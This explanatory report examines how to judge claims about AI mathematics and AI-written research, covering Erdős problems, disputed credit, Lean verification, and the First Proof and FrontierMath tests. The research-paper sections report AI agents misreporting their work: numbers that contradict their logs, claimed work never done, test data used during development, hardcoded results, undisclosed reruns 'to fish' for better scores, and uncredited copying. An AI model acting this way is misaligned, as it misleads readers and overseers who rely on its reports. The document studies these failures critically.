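Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, but the solutions were already in the literature. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. GPT-5 had found papers that those searches missed, which is useful,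 but it had not solved ten problems that had defeated mathematicians. The episode drew attention to the site, and as more AI results followed, Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track them. Outsiders can look up a claimed solution there, which is safer than relying on the announcement.

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, ran their own system on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The system's checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one, and only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

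Eight of those 13 turned out to have earlier solutions. The system had located five of them itself. It seemed to have worked out the other three independently, but people then found them in older work. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper answered another, apparently without its authors noticing. The remaining five solutions, three of them partial, seemed new, though the team had once counted nine. The team judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

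Checking the mathematics was easier than establishing that it was new. The team read the system's logs to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions while working, but could not rule out that the model had learned them in training. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism" and point out that formal verification does not detect it.

OpenAI faced a related problem, a dispute over credit, after it published ten results from its forthcoming model Astra on 1 August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes the results as formally certified. OpenAI said in its announcement that each problem was still unsolved and had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reports mathematicians' objections to two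 of the ten.

One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He told Howlett that the company was running "roughshod over the work of others" and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

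The other result settles a long-standing question about groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. It shows that at least one group cannot be approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but he and his colleagues then found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. His complaint was milder than Miller's and had a different target. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work in the paper, and he blamed a "big PR machine" for an announcement that left it out.

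OpenAI said it took responsibility, and it made the announcement's wording more accurate. The original claim was easy to disprove because two papers, from 2016 and 2019, had made progress within the decade. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, still called the group theory result "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas, and they earn credit for it if they cite their sources.

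AI has solved well-known problems as well as forgotten or half-solved ones. noze's list of the ten includes Erdős problems 146 and 183. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his site to measure AI, writes with Adamczewski that both problems were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. They call the solutions to these two problems and a third a "watershed moment".

Credit can also be disputed when the earlier work is unpublished. On the day OpenAI announced its result on fluids, Scientific American reported an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Outsiders can do little to check such an allegation, because the evidence would be in private messages and the company's logs.

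### What announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao observed that most evidence about AI's ability in mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom draw four shortcomings from the lecture. Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They seldom publish the prompts and conversations that would show how much human mathematicians guided the work. And it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature, and so in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether a newly announced ability is new or last year's model already had it.

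Unreported failures matter because even a poor model succeeds sometimes if it tries often enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)ᵏ. For example, if p is 2% and k is 100, the chance of at least one success is 1−0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table gives this chance for other values of p and k.

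| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single announced success is therefore compatible with every row. Feng and colleagues reported five apparently new solutions from 700 problems, a rate of 0.7%. At that rate, a company that tried 700 similar problems and mentioned only its successes would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success to announce.

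The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one problem usually are not. A model that lacks an essential idea will probably lack it on the next try. If a model can never solve half of the problems on a list and solves each of the others in 4% of attempts, its average is still 2% per attempt. But if it tries a randomly chosen problem 100 times, the chance of at least one success is only about 49%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

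A proof that a reliable checker has accepted is valid no matter how many attempts came before it. With a poor checker, more attempts also produce more wrong answers that look right, such as the 137 flawed solutions that the DeepMind system accepted.

The cost also depends on the number of attempts, as it did for the calendar repairs. OpenAI said that running Astra for its ten August results cost $2,000 in total. If that figure covers only the successful runs, and only one run in fifty succeeded, with failed runs costing about the same as successful ones, the full cost was $100,000.

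Some teams report their failures. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems and published every result. According to Quanta Magazine, the system slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in eight. Readers can therefore calculate that it beat the record on about a third of the problems this team chose.

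A test with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help avoids all of these shortcomings except contamination. To avoid contamination, Adamczewski and Bloom test only on unsolved problems, which have no published solution to copy. The organisers of a project called First Proof set problems that they had solved themselves but never published.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

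On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The researcher Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the company listed "OpenAI" as the only author and said its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a version in Lean.

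OpenAI has since retracted three of the other papers in the release because of a sign error, and Buzzard notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean can catch such errors, but a formal proof is hard to learn from. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a comment that most or all of the papers were also hard to read, even for experts, and that someone had asked Claude, a competitor's model, for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The best evidence on whether that proof was new is an expert's opinion. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

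The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

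The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It applied four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging any AI-written Lean proof. Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and it is short enough for a number theorist to read in a minute. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Comparator and con-leche confirmed this. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof.

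*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, the challenge file and the commands to run, so an outsider can repeat the check. Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. The fastest checker needs about 50, and took less than four minutes on a machine running 64 tasks in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, so a suspicious reader might not consider him fully independent of the company. This is a small concern because other people have obtained dozens of matching results. Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true for a reader without a machine that can run the checks, but the authority here consists of many people and programs, which would all have had to make compatible mistakes for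 the verification to be wrong.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, how many approaches failed, what the work cost or who had which idea. Readers depend on Alpöge for that information. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, contrasts these months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" is a fair summary if it means a mathematician and a model did it together, but the public evidence doesn't show that the model could have done it alone.

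Outsiders do know of one earlier failure. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes a staff member asking an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed but improved a known bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann expected them. Anthropic remarked that anyone familiar with the problem's difficulty might have expected the failure. The complete proof appeared 102 days later.

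## Research papers written by AI, read with and without their logs

A formal proof contains everything that a program like Lean needs to check it, but an empirical paper only describes experiments that were run elsewhere. Suppose an AI agent writes that its new method averaged 84% over ten runs, against 81% for an older method. The 84% may belong to a different experiment, the agent may have made thirty runs and averaged the best ten, or its code may have skipped the step that the paper presents as the main idea. The sentence would read the same in every case, so a reader needs the code and the logs to tell them apart.

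Some errors are visible in the text alone. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication* that statcheck, a program that recalculates published statistics in psychology, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. People wrote those papers, so careless reporting is not unique to AI. Readers can also look up the references. In *FARS* (2026), a report on an automated system that wrote 166 papers, reviewers are asked to look for invented references, among other faults, but also to compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output.

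Missing information is harder to notice than a mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the reviewers may also have objected to much that was correct.

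### Papers that contradict their own records

In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study based largely at Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues had nine AI agents write research papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. Each agent attempted all 15 with no time limit and submitted a paper, code and logs for each one. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then used checklists to assess whether the work was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. The scientists had edited the checklists, and the agents had seen the conditions in advance. None of the 135 papers passed on all three counts, and 114 failed on honesty.

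The table lists the kinds of dishonesty the judge recorded, and one paper can have several. The last column describes what a reader could have found without the code and logs.

| Defect | Papers | Visible in the paper alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 | No |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Only if two numbers in the text also clash |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 | No |
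| The agent used the final test data while developing its method | 23 | Only if the agent admits it |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Sometimes, if the conclusion goes beyond the reported results |
| Results for the older method are wrong | 15 | Sometimes, if someone has published the same test |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 | No |

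Someone reading only the manuscripts would therefore have missed nearly all instances of the three most common defects. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the judge's written reasons. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repeated runs but had done nine. A third described a term in its equations that the final simulation never used.

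A single fault on the honesty checklist was enough to fail a paper, and some of these faults would matter little to a reader. Even if a paper needed to satisfy only 90% of the checklist, only 31 would pass instead of 21. GPT-6 Astra passed the full honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

An agent's own summary of its logs can be wrong too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the same script, so it reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. Finding the gap required comparing the logs with the original plan.

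The figure of 114 also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues showed some of the papers to the scientists who had proposed the follow-ups, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of theirs on whether a paper had met its goal. This supports the judge's scientific verdicts but did not test its honesty verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on honesty and failed 18, while GPT-6 Astra, the first judge, had passed six. The two agreed on 22 papers, and nobody worked out which was right on the other eight. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so that ranking does not seem to be simply the result of an OpenAI model's bias towards its own family.

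### Tracing a number to its run

Lee and colleagues published the agents' files, which let Alfaqeeh and colleagues study the failures as outsiders, without rerunning any agent. They asked whether the agents had invented the unsupported numbers in these papers. Two members of the team labelled a sample of numbers by hand, and 211 of these were reported results. For 158 of them, the files contained the same value for the same quantity. Of the other 53, six appeared nowhere in the agent's files, and 47 appeared there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After correcting for how it drew the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

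One paper reported the baseline's accuracy as the new method's. Another presented the standard deviation from a different run as an error value. Searching the files for the reported value catches almost none of these mistakes, and it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the labelled sample.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that looks for the right source as well as the right value. It takes a number from the paper together with the words around it, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the result files for values that round to that number and compares the words attached to each value with the words in the paper. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set of words in the file, the score is

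|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

where |C ∩ E| counts the words they share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in either. Suppose the sentence in the paper has nine relevant words, the label in the file has four, and three are the same. There are then ten different words in all, and the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. The program requires at least 0.12.

A file full of similar numbers with similar labels could reach that score by chance, so the program repeats the search with ten false values close to the reported number. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten.

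One agent reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human labels matched the program's decision in both cases.

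Of the 85 numbers that the program certified in the labelled sample, 78 came from the right source (92%, with a margin of error from 84% to 97%). But it certified only about 23% of the numbers in a set of papers that the team had kept aside for the final test. Of the 126 numbers that it did not certify in the whole labelled sample, 80 were also traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them. The program often misses a traceable number because the sentence contains several others, which dilutes the match, or because the label in the file is too vague.

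A certified number therefore probably belongs to the experiment the paper describes, but a person still has to look up the uncertified ones. An AI model can help with that. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute their results to poor record-keeping rather than invention. This is plausible for the numbers, but the files show where a number came from, not why the agent used it. The findings about numbers are also no excuse for the 68 papers whose authors claimed work they had not completed.

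### Reruns missing from the write-up

A number can mislead even when it comes from the run that the paper names. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable achieved no real gain.

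The write-ups gave a better impression than the logs did. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its scores follow a bell curve around the old method's score. The best of ten runs will then be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above that score. A reader who sees only the best run would think the new method is an improvement. A tool that traces numbers to their source could correctly certify that run's score, because the run did happen.

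The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they don't claim to know whether the models meant to cheat or were confused.

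The transcripts also helped in judging novelty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score with a partial copy of it. Its write-up did not mention the method, but its transcript showed that it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, SDPO. This was one task based on one human paper, so it is weak evidence of how often AI write-ups mislead.

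### Original authors as reviewers

A reader can sometimes reject a paper from its text alone. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables has drifted from what a prediction model was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the two research questions, with six days for each, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and internet access. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

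The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had concluded that no usable signal existed after a few had failed. The engineering was much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help.

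Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to work out what had gone wrong, and they name five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative response to problems | When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
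| Failure to backtrack | One agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new one in the more than 100 hours that remained |
| Poor sense of resources | Both agents left over half of their model budget unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent skipped a paid review it had been told to get |

The reviewers could see the weak data and faulty reasoning in the manuscripts, but without the logs they could not have seen how early the agents stopped searching. In a manuscript, a failed search looks like evidence that there is nothing to find, even if the search was short.

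The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model, Opus 4.8, failed the honesty check on all 15 of its papers, but Lee and colleagues used a different standard. They failed a paper for any mismatch with its records, even one that made the result no more impressive. The set-ups also differed, as the main agent in the NeurIPS test had instructions to double-check its helpers' work. It caught five false or invented results before they reached the final draft.

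Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They released the reviews and one project's detailed logs so that others could judge, but withheld the other project's logs because the paper by human researchers was still unpublished. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research.

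### What blind reviewers see

Papers by AI have also passed blind review, in which the reviewers do not know who wrote them. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, another AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

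These systems are more than a year older than the agents in the 2026 studies, so better models do not explain why they passed. Their reviewers had an easier question. A blind reviewer typically has a few hours to judge whether the manuscript makes a convincing and useful contribution, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. Nobody expects them to trace a number through the logs to the run that produced it.

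Acceptance is partly luck, even as a judgment of the manuscript alone. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A company can take advantage of this by submitting many cheap AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. Sakana's result is easier to interpret because readers know that it submitted three papers.

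## Tests that outsiders set and run

Sakana told readers how many papers it had submitted, but it still chose the papers and the workshop. A company has much less opportunity to make its model look better than it is if someone else picks the problems, runs the system and marks the answers. First Proof, a project led by research mathematicians, moved to this arrangement over three rounds of testing in 2026.

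### First Proof's three rounds

In February the project released ten questions from its organisers' own research. *First Proof* (2026), its founding paper, explains that most of them were lemmas, intermediate results that mathematicians use to build larger proofs. The organisers posted their unpublished proofs online, encrypted, and let anyone try the questions for a week with any AI system before releasing the solutions.

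OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts. Six days later, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the attempts had "a high chance of being correct". It had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The open format therefore worked well for checking the answers.

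Outsiders could not check how OpenAI's model had reached its proofs. OpenAI said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and had asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they had also picked the best of a few attempts. The company was open about this help, but outsiders could not tell how much it mattered. Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that nobody could verify that other entrants' systems had worked without human help either.

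*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran every system themselves for the June round. Each entrant supplied code that called publicly available models. The organisers started it on a fresh rented computer, gave it ten new, unpublished problems, and allowed it 24 hours with no further human input. Thirty expert referees then marked the 39 solutions, one short of the full 40 because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. The referees knew each solution only by a random animal name. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections, meaning ones the referee would trust a specialist to make without checking the result.

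The best of the four systems was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which ChatGPT could consult Claude and Gemini. Castelvecchi gives its score as six out of ten, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives six or seven because some answers fell on the border between needing minor and major corrections. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, entered on its own, got four or five. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

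The referees' reports include many details that a company would have little reason to announce. The AI solutions tended to explain routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones. Several answers to problem 2 borrowed phrases, and even the labels in the argument, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, without citing it. Abouzaid told Howlett that some wrong answers had cost almost $1,000 in model fees.

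Some of the strongest systems did not take part. The organisers accepted only public models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. That ruled out Aletheia, which Google designed for mathematics, and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. Anthropic donated money to the project but did not submit a model. The June scores are therefore good evidence about what the public could use that month, but not about the best AI in existence.

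The score of six out of ten also doesn't measure how often AI would solve the lemmas that mathematicians ordinarily meet, because the test left out problems that were easy for the AI of the day. Before the organisers settled on the ten problems, the people who wrote them tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any. The organisers dropped two other candidates because a model had found a published result that more or less answered them.

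| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Nobody could check | None during the run | None during the run |
| Marking | Informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees, with negative marks for wrong answers |
| Best reported result | At least five likely correct, by OpenAI's own estimate | Six or seven | Nine |

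First Proof (2026) reported that in October ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. By the organisers' count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's own entry each solved two more problems than in June. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Anthropic took part this time with Siege, a set of instructions for its model Claude Opus 5.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege solved three problems and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none.

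Declining to answer made sense because wrong answers could now lose marks. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a system's answer is right with probability q. Its expected mark is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it should answer only if q is above one half. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, observes that the penalty brings the burden of reading an incorrect proof into the evaluation. It also warns against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, since both the problems and the marking had changed.

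Ten problems is a small sample, a limitation acknowledged in the founding paper. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average would score eight or more in about one round out of six, and four or fewer about as often. A gain of two problems between rounds could easily result from luck or easier problems. Two entrants each gained two problems, which is slightly more convincing than a single gain, but ProofCouncil also used OpenAI's model, so the gains weren't independent.

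### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof needs thirty experts every time it tests a new system. Epoch AI avoids this in FrontierMath Erdős by using the proof checker Comparator to mark answers. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Bloom selected the problems from the 652 that his website listed as open, choosing those whose solution, if a human found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test contains 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean, which a model must prove or disprove.

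Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. All models use the same published harness, which has no internet access but includes an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. No human helps the models. These rules address most of Tao's complaints about company announcements.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The Astra run cost about $20,000 in total, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

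These scores describe models from the summer of 2026. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's test page listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions from anyone. That total is not a newer score for any model, since solvers could use whatever help and budget they liked. But it makes future scores harder to interpret, because a new model may have learned those solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on the conjectures that were still open when their training data ended.

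Claimants who run their own tests can also report their failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of 6 October and found that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI classified 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems. Knowing the total is an advance on most announcements. But OpenAI chose the problems, and it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Nobody can say whether 6% on OpenAI's list is better or worse than 3% on Bloom's.

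### What a score of zero means

Four models solved none of the 68 conjectures, but that doesn't mean their success rate on such problems is zero. If a model solves a fraction p of problems like these, the chance that it fails all 68 is (1 − p)⁶⁸, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a proof. For a rate of 1% this is about 50%, so a model with that rate would score zero half the time. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with 68 failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

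p = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) ≈ 0.043

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 4.3%. If the true rate were higher, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of solving at least one conjecture. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, which is 4.4% here. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. Humanize solved none of First Proof's ten October problems, and the same calculation gives it an upper bound of 26%.

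GPT-6 Astra's 3% is below the 4.3% bound, so on these scores alone, any one of the other four models might be as good as Astra and have had worse luck. Adamczewski and Bloom have better evidence that the difference is real, because they gave Astra further attempts, with varying settings and often larger budgets. In total, Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its successes were evidently not flukes. The other models failed on both conjectures.

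The repeated attempts also show that assuming a single rate p is too simple. Astra almost always solves a few of these conjectures and seems to have little chance on most. It never solved 63 of them, including 56 on which it completed between two and five attempts each, for a total of 172 failures. The 4.3% is best read as an average over problems like those on the list. Bloom picked them by hand for their interest and difficulty, so the bound doesn't apply to easier problems or to fields that Erdős neglected.

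It also does not carry over to other budgets. The further attempts brought Astra's total to five of 68 conjectures, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra found two of the three extra solutions in only one attempt out of three.

Requiring proofs in Lean can also lower a model's score. A model may find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before formalizing it, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham mentions an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalize. A mathematician who needs only a prose proof might find these models more useful than their scores suggest.

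### Why a company's score can differ from an independent one

Most published scores come from ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. A company typically reports its model's scores on the day of release, and independent testers publish theirs later. These scores can differ widely. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

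OpenAI's figure of 25% and Epoch's of 10% could both have been correct. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and the two had tested on different versions of the problem set. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed slightly from the one it had tested in December. But someone who paid for o3 because of the 25% score would have received a model that performed closer to Epoch's figure.

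The harness used to run a model can raise or lower its score. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own, while two harnesses that used it solved nine and four. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists other models alongside Astra in both harnesses, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the harness. Still, one of the two, MerLean, did worse than a plain prompt to one of its own models, so an independent tester with a poorly designed harness could easily underestimate a model.

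A harness can also distort a comparison between models. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, discusses OpenAI's score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. As MindStudio says, this is fair if the finished product does the same. But a chart compared that score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, so part of the apparent progress may have come from the adapter.

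A test's budget can affect its result, as Epoch showed by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the test on Erdős problems began, so Epoch's harness calculated costs at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture, the oldest on the list, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom noticed the error and left that result out of the score. Counting it would have raised Astra's score from 3% to 4%.

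ProofCouncil also cost much more than Astra. In October, ProofCouncil scored nine and cost $1,888, while Astra alone scored seven and cost $36, so each of the two additional problems cost over $900. A table that gave only the scores would leave out this difference in cost.

A company could truthfully report different scores for the same model, depending on how many tries it allowed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the model GPT-5 Pro on 48 of FrontierMath's hardest problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but eight different problems (17%) over the two runs combined.

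**Contamination.** An independent tester cannot remove what a model learned before the test. It can only use problems that the model is unlikely to have seen, which is harder when the company being tested has paid for them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to the problems and solutions for 28 of one set of 48. Epoch withholds the other 20. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the 28, but outsiders can compare a model's results on the two groups. A far higher score on the 28 would be reason to suspect contamination, though a small difference would mean little with so few problems.

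Readers can't compare a company's score with an independent one until they know the model version, harness, budget, number of tries and set of problems behind each. If the company leaves these out, the independent score is usually the better guide to what an ordinary user will get, though it may underestimate what the model can do with skilled elicitation.

### When the test itself is faulty

Independent testing doesn't help if the test marks correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most quoted tests of AI programming, consists of 500 real faults from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault and writes a patch, and automatic tests check whether the patch works. The test is called "Verified" because OpenAI had programmers review the tasks in 2024 and remove unsuitable ones.

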